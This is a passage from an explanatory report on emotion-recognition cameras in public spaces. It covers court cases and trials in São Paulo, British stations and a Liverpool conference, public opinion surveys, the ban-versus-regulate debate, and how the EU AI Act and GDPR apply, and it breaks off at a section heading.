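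In a public place, most challenges to a readout would probably have to come from someone other than the passer-by. Staff could have the power to dismiss a readout after speaking to her, and an outside auditor could ask a sample of shoppers how they felt and compare their answers with their readouts. She wouldn't have to discover the system herself in either case, though she might not want to talk to staff.

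The last option is to produce no emotion label. An advertiser could count how many people stopped at the screen, and a shop that wanted to help frustrated customers could put a call button beside the shelf. The woman could press it if she needed help with the price, or ignore it and finish her sums.

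## Where have such systems been used in public, and what happened?

Operators have used software like the fictional shop's on metro passengers, rail commuters and conference visitors. The best-documented cases date from 2018 to 2024. The software has changed since then, but the cases are still useful because what an operator tells people and who can object don't depend much on the model.

### Advertising doors on the São Paulo metro

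ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro under a public concession, announced its "interactive digital doors" in April 2018 and put them in seven stations. Each had a sensor on a pair of platform doors, next to a screen showing advertisements and passenger information. The US company AdMobilize supplied the software, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*.

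Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, collected ViaQuatro's statements about the doors, and the state prosecutor's office, Ministério Público do Estado de São Paulo (2018), quoted them in an opinion for the court. ViaQuatro's president had described the doors as a marketing tool that could help tailor messages to particular audiences and increase sales. In a press release in May, the company said the software interpreted expressions that "suggest four types of emotion", and estimated gender from the shape of the face and age group from height. An email from the company listed only anger, joy and neutrality as outputs.

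The prosecutor found no sign in this material that ViaQuatro had told passengers about the readouts or asked for their consent. He also thought the design hid the camera, because people looking at the advertisement would not notice they were being filmed.

Idec sued ViaQuatro on 30 August 2018, according to Instituto Alana (2019), a children's rights organisation that joined the case because the cameras also filmed children. The court soon ordered ViaQuatro to switch off the cameras within 48 hours or pay R$50,000 a day, and later told it to cover them with stickers. ViaQuatro complied and asked to use the screens again with the cameras covered. The court replied that it had never banned the screens, so the advertisements could continue without the readouts.

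### What ViaQuatro said in its defence

ViaQuatro told the court that the doors detected faces but did not recognise anyone. It said the system stored no images and produced only statistics, such as how many people passed, how long they looked, and their gender, age group and emotions. The company also pointed out that the metro authority had approved the doors, and argued that the income helped keep fares down.

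Some of this is plausible, and nobody in the case proved that the doors identified anyone. But the 37th Civil Court of São Paulo's *Judgment* (2021) placed the burden of proof on ViaQuatro, because the company ran a public service and admitted recording passengers. ViaQuatro never asked for an expert to examine the installed doors. Instead, it offered an expert report from another lawsuit, which three individuals had brought against it and lost. The judge refused to admit the report because Idec had not been able to question the expert. That expert had also tested identical equipment rather than the doors in the stations.

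That other lawsuit suggests how much can depend on who objects. The prosecutor's office noted that the individuals had faced the company alone, with less information, technical knowledge and money. (The expert may also simply have been right about the doors.)

The judge added that even if the doors recognised nobody, ViaQuatro had captured passengers' images for commercial gain without their knowledge or consent. She considered security cameras, by contrast, necessary and acceptable. She also adopted the prosecutors' answers to the arguments about fares and official approval, which were that only ViaQuatro profited and that the state could not give away citizens' rights.

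On 7 May 2021 the judge banned ViaQuatro from collecting passengers' images or other personal data through the doors without their prior consent. Idec had asked for at least R$100 million in damages, but she awarded R$100,000, partly because there was no proof that the company had shared the images or stored them permanently. Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo* estimates that 350,000 passengers were affected. The award was therefore about 29 centavos per passenger, though the money was to go to a public fund.

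Both sides appealed (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *IDEC vs. Via Quatro*, 2022). On 10 May 2023 the state's appeal court raised the damages to R$500,000, according to Idec (2023). Idec's lawyer described the doors as "a kind of forced market research". ViaQuatro could still appeal at that point, so this may not have been the final ruling.

In the 2021 judgment, the judge didn't discuss whether passengers whom the software labelled angry felt angry. The judge's reasoning would have led to the same result even if every label had been correct.

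### Amazon's software at British stations

Network Rail, the government-owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began trialling AI cameras in stations in 2022. Railnews (2024) lists nine stations: six large ones, including London Euston, Leeds and Glasgow Central, and three smaller ones managed by others. Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group that uncovered the trials, counts eight stations (*UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts*, 2024).

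In one part of the trials, a camera photographed people as they crossed a "virtual tripwire" near the ticket barriers, and the system sent the pictures to Amazon's Rekognition software, according to Security Today's *UK train stations tested CCTV cameras with emotion recognition tech*. The documents Big Brother Watch obtained describe a system that could assess whether someone was happy, sad or angry. Network Rail wrote in them that this could help to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue", according to *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* (Lancefield, 2024).

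The plan to measure satisfaction went against Amazon's warning that the software doesn't determine how people feel. For example, a passenger could smile at the barrier because a friend was waiting, rather than because they were satisfied.

It isn't clear whether the system ever read anyone's emotions. Network Rail told the PA news agency that no analysis of emotions took place. It acknowledged that the system had sent images to Rekognition to record details such as gender and age range, but said that this part of the programme had ended. However, according to Security Today's summary, Gregory Butler, the head of Purple Transform, a company that worked on the trials, told *WIRED* that emotion recognition was discontinued during the tests and that no images were stored while it was active.

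The two accounts seem to conflict, because a feature has to run before anyone can discontinue it. Rekognition may have returned emotion scores along with age and gender, and nobody analysed them. Or the summaries of Butler's statement may be imprecise, since Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways* reports instead that emotion detection was "ruled out" during the trials. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

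### Did the cameras make the stations safer?

Network Rail defended itself mainly on safety grounds. Its spokesperson said it uses technology to protect passengers, staff and infrastructure from crime and other threats, takes proportionate action, and complies with the law.

The trials produced some evidence of safety benefits. Cisco's *Managed Stations Service Realisation Report* (2023), which the supplier wrote for Network Rail, describes five to seven cameras, along with other sensors, at each of the six large stations. At Reading, the system recorded seven incidents of people trespassing over a wall between 23 January and 13 April. Staff had known about the problem but had no figures or video, and they used this evidence to justify an anti-climb barrier. There were no further incidents after the barrier was completed.

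Reading also had the worst bicycle theft of any British station. The software couldn't reliably recognise a theft, but it could find footage of people with bicycles, which saved the police from searching through hours of video. Cisco reports that thefts fell by 72% year on year and that courts convicted 13 people. Cisco's later blog post, *Towards a more rewarding travel experience*, gives 13 as the number of arrests. A before-and-after comparison at one station can't show how much of the fall the cameras caused, but a drop of that size is at least encouraging.

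None of these benefits depended on reading emotions. The software detected people, bicycles and luggage, and an observer can check those detections against the video. The report's executive summary lists trespass and crime, crowding, and accidents as the priority uses. The safety results therefore support some of the cameras, but not emotion readouts at the ticket barriers. Xataka On's article connects mood detection with spotting aggressive behaviour, but the Network Rail documents that Lancefield quotes give its purposes as customer satisfaction and revenue.

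Jake Hurfurt, Big Brother Watch's head of research, similarly accepted that technology could make railways safer but accused Network Rail of mixing safety tools with "pseudoscientific" ones. He complained to the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator. He also called emotion recognition "discredited", which is fair for claims about individuals, but facial expressions and feelings do have a modest link on average.

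Network Rail's use of smart cameras continued after the trials. Cisco's blog post describes a follow-on programme to use the technology more widely. It also advertises a breakdown of each station's crowd by demographic group, updated every two minutes "with no personal information held", to guide retail and marketing. The post does not mention emotions.

### Twenty-four cameras at a conference

In February 2020, people at a conference on government purchasing in Liverpool walked around an exhibition floor under 24 discreetly placed cameras. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, software from the Texas company Zenus tracked their movements and analysed their faces at five to ten frames a second. The software estimated each person's gender and age group, and scored their expressions for "happiness" and "engagement" as they looked at different displays.

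About a year later, Zenus's chief executive, Panos Moutafis, was still pleased with the results and said he hadn't seen many commercial systems reach this level of accuracy. Zenus had validated the software partly with live tests in which people reported how they felt when the camera took their picture. That is the right kind of test, but the article gives no results, so readers can't tell how often the readouts matched what people said they felt.

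Moutafis also said the system works when people wear masks, hats and sunglasses, and when there is no lighting. He may have meant that it can still find faces in those conditions, which is easier than labelling them correctly.

Zenus's customers mainly wanted to compare parts of an event. At another trade show, the company told Hilton Hotels that an event with puppies and ice cream was more engaging than the open bar. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review of facial expressions, told the magazine that systems that combine many people's reactions will generally be more accurate than systems that judge individuals.

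But systematic errors don't average out, and the puppies and the bar may have attracted different people. The same article describes a 2020 study of photographs of US Congress members. The researchers judged that 91% of the women and 86% of the men were smiling, but Google's image software applied the label "smile" to more than 90% of the women and fewer than 25% of the men.

Errors like these would make an area with more women seem happier even if everyone's mood were the same. Zenus's software may not have this bias, but a customer would need test results to know.

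### Signs instead of consent

It is also unclear how much the Liverpool visitors knew. Moutafis told Scientific American that Zenus puts up signs and notices on meeting screens, but also that it advises clients to put up a sign, which suggests that the client can decide whether to do so. He said that "explicit consent is not needed" and that people typically don't mind the cameras and forget about them. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of approval, because anyone who didn't notice a sign may not have known about the system.

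He also said that the software uploads only mood and position data, not pictures of faces. If true, this is a stronger safeguard than a promise to delete pictures later, because there is no central store of faces to leak. The safeguard doesn't affect whether the system actually measured happiness.

Paul Ekman, who had worked with companies developing emotion software, criticized this approach. He told the magazine that companies use the technology to sell people things they might not otherwise buy, and that the law should require companies to get consent from each person they scan. The article reports no complaints from people who attended the Liverpool conference, and it doesn't suggest that Zenus changed its product because of the event.

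### A plan for 50,000 shops

The closest real example to the woman's shop is a plan from VSBLTY, a Canadian company whose software analyses shoppers' demographics and their reactions to products. In December 2020 it said it would work with the Mexican brewer Grupo Modelo to set up camera networks in 50,000 convenience stores and neighbourhood shops in Mexico and other Latin American countries by 2027.

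The number is a goal, not a count of shops with working cameras. The announcement is good evidence of what VSBLTY thought it could sell. Its chief executive, Jay Hutton, told Scientific American that advertisers already know a lot about the audiences they reach online and want similar information about people in physical shops. He also said VSBLTY stores no facial images or other data that could identify someone.

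Suppliers of research tools make similarly broad promises. In 2020 the Danish company iMotions claimed that its product was a step towards "objectively understanding" what drives purchases, as quoted in *Reading Faces*, a history of how people have interpreted faces. Such claims don't show that any shop analyses its customers' faces, or that the analysis would be accurate.

### Airports and borders

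The largest programme of this kind, the US Transportation Security Administration's SPOT, used people rather than software. From 2007 to 2013, the agency spent $900 million on it, and officers watched airport passengers for behaviour that might reveal bad intentions. *Reading Faces* reports that the Department of Homeland Security and the Government Accountability Office judged SPOT scientifically invalid, and that critics accused it of racial bias.

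The European Union funded an automated alternative called iBorderCtrl. Travellers would upload their documents, then answer questions from an animated border guard on a webcam while software analysed their "micro-gestures" for signs of lying. The researchers finished the first phase in 2019, after tests in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. This was a trial of lie detection, which requires a further inference from the face than emotion detection does. A nervous traveller who is telling the truth might move in much the same way as a liar. Unlike the passengers in São Paulo, travellers would at least know that they were being filmed. Opponents went to court to have the project's evaluation documents made public.

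*Reading Faces* also describes growing use of emotion detection in China for public security, driving safety and monitoring pupils' attention in classrooms, but this is a general trend that can't be compared in detail with the cases above. The book presents this as worrying because much of the technology rests on Ekman's categories, which people in China may not apply in the same way. In one experiment with photographs of emotional expressions, 50 medical students in Hong Kong agreed with Western observers about most emotions but mainly saw interest as surprise and disgust as distress. The experiment is weak evidence about modern Chinese software, because developers may train it on local faces and labels.

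### Suppliers that dropped the feature

Some suppliers have pulled back from emotion recognition. In 2022 Microsoft began withdrawing the emotion feature of Azure Face, its face-analysis service, and *Reading Faces* reports that it phased out general public access to the service. Microsoft's website had warned that facial expressions alone "do not represent the internal states of people", which the book suggests may explain the decision. According to Scientific American, Lauren Rhue's audit had found that Microsoft's software labelled Black basketball players as contemptuous three times as often as White players when their expressions were ambiguous.

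HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, has stopped using visual analysis in its assessments. Amazon has kept its emotion feature and relies on the warning in its documentation. The British trials suggest that such a warning may have little effect, since Network Rail's documents included a proposal to use the software to measure satisfaction anyway.

When one supplier withdraws, its customers can switch to another. A shopkeeper who lost access to Azure Face, for example, could still buy emotion software from MorphCast or use a general-purpose AI model, which can often supply an emotion label.

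### How the public found out

People can object to a readout only if they know about it, and in these cases they rarely learned about it from a notice beside the camera.

| System | How the wider public learned of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo doors | The operator's press releases | Around the launch |
| British stations | A freedom of information request | About two years after the trials began |
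| Liverpool conference | The vendor's interview with a magazine | About a year after the event |
| Modelo shops | The vendor's announcement | Before the planned rollout |

ViaQuatro publicized that its doors could read emotions because it wanted advertisers to know, and this publicity gave its opponents much of their evidence. Idec sued less than five months after the first press release. Passengers on the platform were still no better informed. The state's public defenders, who joined Idec's lawsuit, argued that people lacked even the minimum information they would need to object.

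The public learned of the emotion feature in Britain only because Network Rail, as a public body, had to answer Big Brother Watch's request. News reports then claimed more than the evidence supported. The Independent's *AI cameras used to detect train passengers’ emotions without them knowing* said the software could detect whether someone was "happy, sad or hungry", presumably meaning "angry", and the newspaper published Network Rail's denial in a later article. By then Network Rail had ended the age and gender analysis, so passengers who walked through the barriers in 2022 had no chance to avoid it.

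Nobody can use a freedom of information request to find out what a private shop does with its cameras. Unless the shop puts up a sign, a shopper would find out only if the vendor publicized its product, an employee talked or a journalist asked.

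## Would people object if the readouts were accurate?

Suppose the woman in the shop really was frustrated, because the price of rice had gone up again and she could no longer afford the large packet. The readout would be accurate, and she might mind it more than a wrong one. She couldn't truthfully say that she was only doing the sums, and the shop would know something about her that she hadn't chosen to tell anyone.

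People who object to emotion readouts often complain both that wrong readouts misjudge people and that correct ones expose them. Knowing Machines (2022), a research project, made both complaints in a submission asking the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. It accused companies of deceptive practices and also objected that their tools encourage "the surveillance and assessment of our intimate, private emotions". A critic can consistently make both complaints because a system may be right about some people and wrong about others, although software that can't detect emotions at all can't reveal them.

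### More accuracy, more exposure

This example again uses 10,000 shoppers, 1,000 of them frustrated. The weaker system below labels 35% of the frustrated shoppers and 10% of the others as "frustrated", while the stronger one labels 90% and 1%, respectively.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated people correctly labelled | 350 | 900 |
| Other people wrongly labelled | 900 | 90 |
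| Share of labels that are right | 28% | 91% |

The stronger system wrongly labels far fewer people as frustrated, but it exposes 900 people instead of 350. Each label also reveals more. With the weaker system, most labelled shoppers who denied being frustrated would be telling the truth, so a frustrated shopper could deny it and be believed. With the stronger system, staff would have much better reason to doubt such a denial.

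An accurate system could reveal more about a shopper than other people in the aisle would learn from seeing her face. Onlookers usually glance and forget, whereas a system can label every visitor, keep the labels and send them to someone who wasn't there. Faces also track feelings only weakly, so a system that was nearly always right about feelings would have to use information that onlookers miss. A shopkeeper could fairly reply that an obvious expression was already visible to everyone in the aisle. If the shopper had been swearing at the price tag, a correct label would have exposed very little.

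An inaccurate readout can also lead people to reveal private information. Someone wrongly labelled "hostile" might have to tell a guard that she has just come from a funeral.

### What people say they are comfortable with

Nazanin Andalibi, Alexis Shore Ingber and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion AI in 11 contexts, including public spaces, health care, border control, cars and children's toys. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's announcement, *Feeling unheard* (2025), comfort was low in all 11. People were most comfortable with its use in health care and particularly uneasy about its use in social media, job interviews and consumer research. They were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise than other emotions. The announcement doesn't include comfort scores or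 the ranking of public spaces.

The announcement reports that people with disabilities were significantly less comfortable, but mentions no difference by gender. Its findings on race are harder to follow, because it describes minorities in general as less comfortable but also reports that people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most contexts, with exceptions that included public spaces and job interviews. These findings could both be true if "minorities" includes groups defined by something other than race. People of colour may have more reason to expect a stranger or an interviewer to use a readout against them, but the announcement doesn't give participants' reasons.

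Ingber argues that the technology raises serious privacy concerns even if its inferences are inaccurate, and treats survey respondents' discomfort as evidence. But a respondent could equally give a low comfort score because they expect the software to misread them.

British surveys go back further. Andrew McStay, who studies emotion technology, asked about six uses roughly ten years ago. Andalibi and Buss, in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020), report his results:

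- 50.6% were uncomfortable.
- 30.6% were comfortable if the data were anonymous.
- 8.2% were comfortable even if the data were linked to them.
- 10.4% weren't sure.

Most people who were comfortable at all therefore wanted anonymity, which protects against exposure but doesn't make the readouts more accurate. Half the sample was uncomfortable even when anonymity was one of the options.

McStay and colleagues surveyed 2,068 UK adults in the summer of 2022 about ten uses of emotional AI, including policing and private security. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (2024) reports that most people were uncomfortable with most of these uses, and that age made the largest difference, with older people more concerned. In an earlier survey by McStay, people under 34 were also more accepting of the technology than older people.

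One question described a toy that listens to a child's voice for signs of emotion and tries to cheer up a sad child. People were split on the toy itself (38% comfortable, 34% uncomfortable), but 68% were concerned about where the emotion data would go and who could use it. That concern would apply even if the toy were accurate, since an advertiser would presumably pay more for accurate data about a child.

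In March 2024, the polling company Savanta interviewed 2,316 UK adults and found 40% uncomfortable with software guessing people's emotional state. Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues (2024) surveyed 662 people the same month for *The Future of Biometric Technology for Policing and Law Enforcement*. They found 60% comfortable with police systems that identify people, but only 29% comfortable with systems that infer something about them. Their example of a system that infers was the polygraph, so some people may have been judging lie detectors rather than cameras. Savanta's 40% is lower than McStay's 50.6%, but the questions differed too much to show that people are getting used to the idea.

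Whether people object also depends on how the operator uses the labels. Howell and colleagues cite a survey of more than 3,500 people, at least two years old, in which most found emotion AI acceptable for advertising but not for hiring. The survey presented advertising as a low-stakes use. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the unease about consumer research in Michigan, because people can find a practice acceptable without enjoying it. The shop screen would count as low-stakes only as long as the operator used its labels just to choose the next advertisement.

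All of these surveys share a weakness. According to Georgia Tech, most people don't know that emotion AI exists, so many respondents were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

### Evidence from a more accurate technology

A direct test would be to tell half of a sample that readouts are right 60% of the time and the other half that they are right 99% of the time, then compare their answers. The published accounts of these surveys describe no such experiment. The closest evidence about felt emotion comes from Grill and Andalibi's interviews with social media users, who saw accurate inferences as uncomfortable and a threat to their agency. Andalibi and Buss's 13 interviews appear to be the same ones, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. One interviewee compared emotional data to "therapist notes". The software's purpose affected how uncomfortable some interviewees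 were but made no difference to others.

Police facial recognition is a useful comparison because its accuracy has improved and people still argue about it. Revealing Reality's *ICO Biometrics Report* surveyed 3,216 people in February 2025. Those who thought the technology was accurate were more comfortable with police using it, and 53% chose accuracy as a priority for regulation, more than any other option. But the strongest predictors of discomfort were concerns about civil liberties, privacy and police relying on the technology too much. This suggests that better accuracy would win some people over, but substantial objections would remain. The survey can't show that believing the technology is accurate makes people more comfortable with it, though, since people who already like it may assume that it works.

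A search in December 2026 found no poll from that year about emotion readouts, but there are several about facial recognition. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports a May Opinium poll in which more than three in five Britons feared being wrongly implicated and almost 60% saw the technology as a step towards a surveillance state. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least roughly a fifth of respondents held both views. Some of the fear of error may be out of date, since researchers writing in Policing Insight have found that people's awareness of the technology's accuracy lags behind its progress.

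Many people will accept less privacy for a purpose they value. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 53% would give up some privacy in public spaces to help police catch more criminals, while 24% put privacy first. They probably would not make the same trade to help a shop increase its sales. In Stockwell and colleagues' survey, 79% trusted police forces to use biometric systems, but only 38% trusted retailers.

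### What is different about public places

Passers-by have few practical ways to opt out, and often don't know the camera is there. There is good evidence for this concern in how operators have installed the systems. A sign helps only people who can go elsewhere. Some people would accept less notice if the purpose were safety. In the Revealing Reality survey, 61% considered the effectiveness of police facial recognition more important than always telling the public about it.

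People may also feel pressure to manage their faces. The evidence for this comes from workplaces. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) interviewed 15 US workers, who saw emotion AI as a deep violation of privacy. It warns that the technology may enforce *emotional labour*, the work of showing the feelings an employer wants, such as smiling while upset. For shoppers and passengers this is still only an argument, and most of them have less to lose than an employee does. The argument also applies mainly to systems that read facial expressions rather than felt emotion. If a system could detect felt emotion reliably, a polite smile would no longer hide anything, so people would not feel pressure to smile, but they would also lose a way to keep their feelings private.

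People may stay away from a protest if they expect cameras to record their anger. JUSTICE, a British legal charity, asked the government in 2026 to consider freedom of expression and assembly when it sets rules for police biometrics. That is a reason for caution, but the closest evidence on whether people would stay away is about facial recognition. In Savanta's poll, 31% agreed that they would avoid an event where it was in use, and 39% disagreed. Revealing Reality found that 72% were comfortable with police using live facial recognition to find suspects at large events, but 63% were comfortable with its use to monitor protests. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they will, and an anonymous count of angry faces would probably deter fewer people than a system that identified them.

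Reuse worries people even when they accept the original purpose. Stockwell and colleagues found 57% uncomfortable with police and private companies sharing biometric data for purposes such as tackling shoplifting. However, the public cases described earlier include no proven example of an operator passing on emotion readouts. Operators would be more tempted to reuse accurate readouts because they would be worth more.

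A related fear is that companies will use people's moods to manipulate them, for instance by showing a tempting advertisement to someone who is upset. McStay's research group also held focus groups with 46 people in 2021, where one participant objected to software that profiles feelings: "It's a human emotion. We own it." But *On manipulation by emotional AI* acknowledges that researchers have barely studied whether systems that read faces or bodies can manipulate anyone.

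Officials have already treated mood as a reason for suspicion. Andalibi and Buss report that Russian officials at the Sochi Olympics used video software to pick out agitated spectators by measuring vibrations of their facial muscles. Their account doesn't show what happened to those spectators. Even perfect readouts wouldn't make this practice fair, because angry people aren't necessarily dangerous. If one in 200 angry passengers went on to hit someone, a guard who stopped all 200 would be right about every passenger's mood but would stop 199 people who wouldn't have hit anyone.

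JUSTICE wants any method the police use to be scientifically valid, which would exclude "pseudo-scientific inferential tools". An accurate emotion reader would meet that requirement, but JUSTICE would still want each use to be necessary, proportionate and aimed at addressing serious harm.

### When a correct readout would help

Some people would want others to notice how they feel. A passenger in severe distress on a platform might not be able to ask for help, and a member of staff could help them greatly by coming over to talk. If the system were accurate, the help would matter more to that passenger than the exposure, and a false alarm would only mean a brief conversation for someone else. The public seems open to uses of this kind. Savanta found 58% comfortable with software that assesses health or helps to diagnose disease, and 46% comfortable with software that detects tired drivers.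 However, none of the tests described earlier shows that a camera can reliably find distressed people in a station. Operators would also have to prevent the system from being used to remove people whose distress bothers other customers.

*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Participants thought employers might use emotion AI to support their wellbeing, improve their working environment or reduce bias, but the risks they described outweighed these benefits.

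Accessibility is another promising use. Andalibi and Buss mention systems that help autistic people with communication, for instance by suggesting what another person's expression might mean. The user chooses the system and can ignore it, but the person whose face it reads may not have agreed to it. This seems a modest intrusion in a conversation, because the other person is already showing their face to the user, who is only trying to understand it as others do. The intrusion would be larger if the device stored its emotion labels.

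Researchers and event organisers often need no information about individuals. Someone studying whether a redesigned station makes passengers calmer could discard the images and keep only averages. Andalibi and Buss cite research on depression and Twitter in which people were more comfortable with monitoring of groups than of individuals. But averages protect people only if the groups are large. A summary showing that all three people at a bus stop are frustrated exposes each of them.

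### Ban it, regulate it or redesign it

Six researchers planned to debate these choices at a conference in November 2024. *What should we do with Emotion AI?* (Andalibi, Stark and colleagues, 2024), the panel's outline, describes their work and the disagreements they intended to discuss, but not what they said on the day.

Rosalind Picard wrote the book that founded the field, *Affective Computing*, and co-founded the emotion-software company Affectiva. She said in an interview that some current uses of the technology worried her so deeply that she was holding back on work her field could do. She asked how to go forward with safeguards that protect people.

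Jonathan Gratch and Daniel McDuff also develop such systems. Gratch studies whether software can predict when an exchange between colleagues or with a customer is turning into a conflict, and whether it can teach people to handle one. McDuff, who co-wrote the studies of office workers and frustrated smiles, works on sensing for health and wellbeing. Both have published evidence of errors in emotion readouts, so a lack of knowledge about those errors doesn't fully explain the panel's division.

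Luke Stark, a historian of technology, is hostile to emotion AI. Howell and colleagues credit his work with tracing links between emotion AI and racist pseudoscience, and this history is one reason some critics want a ban. A ban on these grounds is most persuasive for systems that judge character or intentions from a face, and harder to justify for an autistic person's own device or a program that reports only that someone smiled.

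Andalibi puts more weight on how sensitive the information is. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), she calls for US regulation of emotion AI and emotion data, and argues that the technology often worsens the problems it is supposed to solve. She and Buss argued that respecting the complexity of people's emotions doesn't necessarily mean building software that infers them more accurately. Her objections would therefore still apply if the readouts became much more accurate, unlike objections based only on bad science.

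Noura Howell, the moderator, designs displays that let people question the software's estimates of their emotions, but these displays do little to help passers-by who never see their readouts.

People disagree mainly about whether rules can allow the helpful uses while preventing the harmful ones. The same camera could alert staff to a distressed passenger, show an advertiser who is in a good mood and send a guard after someone who looks angry. Picard's position depends on safeguards that still work after the camera is installed, when an operator may have commercial reasons to add another use. People who doubt the safeguards will last have a reason to support a ban in public places even if they think the software works.

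## What does the law let a person refuse or challenge?

Suppose a man who is late for a train walks through a shopping centre, squinting at the exit signs, and a camera wrongly labels him "angry". The system sends his picture to a security guard, who asks him to leave.

To challenge the label, he has to find out it exists and get a copy. He can then ask the centre to correct it or to stop reading his face, and complain or sue if the centre refuses. How much of this he can do depends on which country he is in, and often on whether the centre kept anything that links the label to him.

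The European Union has the most detailed rules, mainly in two laws. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the organisations that sell or use them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over information about themselves.

### Whom the EU's ban protects

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Under the Act, biometric data include faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm, whether or not they reveal who the person is. The definition therefore covers the camera in the shopping centre, even though the camera doesn't identify the man. Software that infers emotions from written text falls outside the definition because it doesn't use biometric data.

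The Act bans such systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "workplace" broadly to include shops, stadiums and museums, and they extend the ban to job applicants. But the ban protects only people who work or study in these places. A supermarket can't use cameras to track whether its employees are happy, but the ban doesn't stop it from using them to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* also concludes that shop customers fall outside the ban.

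The ban therefore protects the guard but not the man he stops. The shopping centre's staff walk past the same cameras all day, so it would have to find a way to exclude them from the readouts, perhaps by their uniforms.

### Detecting a smile and inferring happiness

Under the AI Act, detecting a "readily apparent" expression, such as a frown or a smile, isn't emotion recognition unless someone uses it to identify or infer an emotion. The European Commission says that a broadcaster counting how often its newsreaders smile at the camera isn't doing emotion recognition. Concluding that a person is happy does count as emotion recognition, as does inferring from the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so a system that warns a tired driver falls outside the definition.

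A readout would probably count as emotion recognition even if the vendor said it reported only how a face would look to other people. The guidelines warn against avoiding the ban by referring to attitudes, and they treat a finding that someone shows "an angry attitude" as covered.

The law is less clear when the screen shows the guard only "brows lowered" and the guard decides that the man is angry. The software has detected an expression, and a human has inferred the emotion. If the centre chose that expression because it wanted to find angry people, a regulator could argue that the centre was using the system to infer emotions, though it might never have written that purpose down.

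Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out other unclear cases. Pain and tiredness can produce expressions that look like emotions, and the guidelines don't distinguish moods from emotions. Engagement is also hard to classify, because the guidelines mention monitoring students' attention or engagement as a use of emotion recognition, but neither word appears in the Act's list of example emotions. Frustration isn't on the list either, though the list isn't exhaustive and the Commission wants regulators to interpret "emotions" broadly.

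### What the man should have been told

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act allows emotion recognition but requires the operator to inform everyone exposed to it, including children. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mention shops and train stations among the places where this duty can apply. Operators can use text, standard icons or speech, but they must inform people by the time they are first exposed, and an easily missed notice isn't enough. One example in the guidelines is a visible notice at every entrance to an exhibition room. The duty also covers recordings that an operator analyses later.

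The AI Act requires the centre to tell people that they are exposed to the system, but not why it uses the system. When the centre processes personal data, the GDPR also requires it to explain its purposes and people's rights. Neither notice would tell the man that the camera had labelled him "angry", or that this was why the guard approached him.

If the law permits emotion recognition for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes and includes appropriate safeguards, police can use it without telling people. The Commission describes this exception in terms of the powers of law enforcement authorities, so a private security guard probably can't rely on it.

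The Act classifies every emotion recognition system that it doesn't ban as *high-risk*. These systems carry stricter duties, such as managing risks, ensuring appropriate accuracy and allowing human oversight. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready first.

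| EU rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people elsewhere | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR rights | Apply since 25 May 2018 |

The centre must already put up a sign about the system, but the system doesn't yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirement. Some systems already on the market in December 2027 may remain exempt from the high-risk duties for longer if their design doesn't change significantly.

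A sign doesn't make the system lawful either, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses. The centre also has to comply with the GDPR if it processes personal data.

### Is a deleted face personal data?

Personal data is information about a person who is directly or indirectly identifiable. Companies that run advertising screens often argue that they hold none, because their software deletes each picture within a second and keeps only a count, such as "one angry adult at 14:32".

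The count probably isn't personal data if nobody can link it to anyone. The picture is harder to classify. The GDPR sets no minimum duration for processing, and people who know the man could recognise him from a clear picture. But identification has to be reasonably likely, and the operator may argue that nobody can look at a picture that exists for a fraction of a second inside a sealed device. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that video of a recognisable person is personal data, but that case concerned a home security camera that stored its recordings.

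The stronger argument seems to be that the brief analysis does process personal data, because the device captures a recognisable face and the operator could change how long it keeps the picture. Either way, the shopping centre can't use the deletion argument in the man's case, because its system sent his picture to a guard so that the guard could find him.

His picture may still not count as biometric data under the GDPR, which defines the term more narrowly than the AI Act does. The GDPR's definition covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and its strictest rules apply only when the purpose is to identify someone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives a similar example in its guidelines on video cameras. The strictest rules don't cover a shop that classifies customers by age and gender to choose advertisements,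 if it creates no template for identifying them and processes no other sensitive data.

Feelings aren't on the GDPR's list of specially protected data either, although a label such as "depressed" could count as health data. The centre therefore wouldn't normally need the man's explicit consent. It could claim a *legitimate interest* in security, but only if the readouts are necessary for security and the man's interests don't outweigh the centre's. Low accuracy would weaken this claim, because it is hard to argue that the centre needs a system to find angry people if most of the people it flags are calm.

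### Getting the label and correcting it

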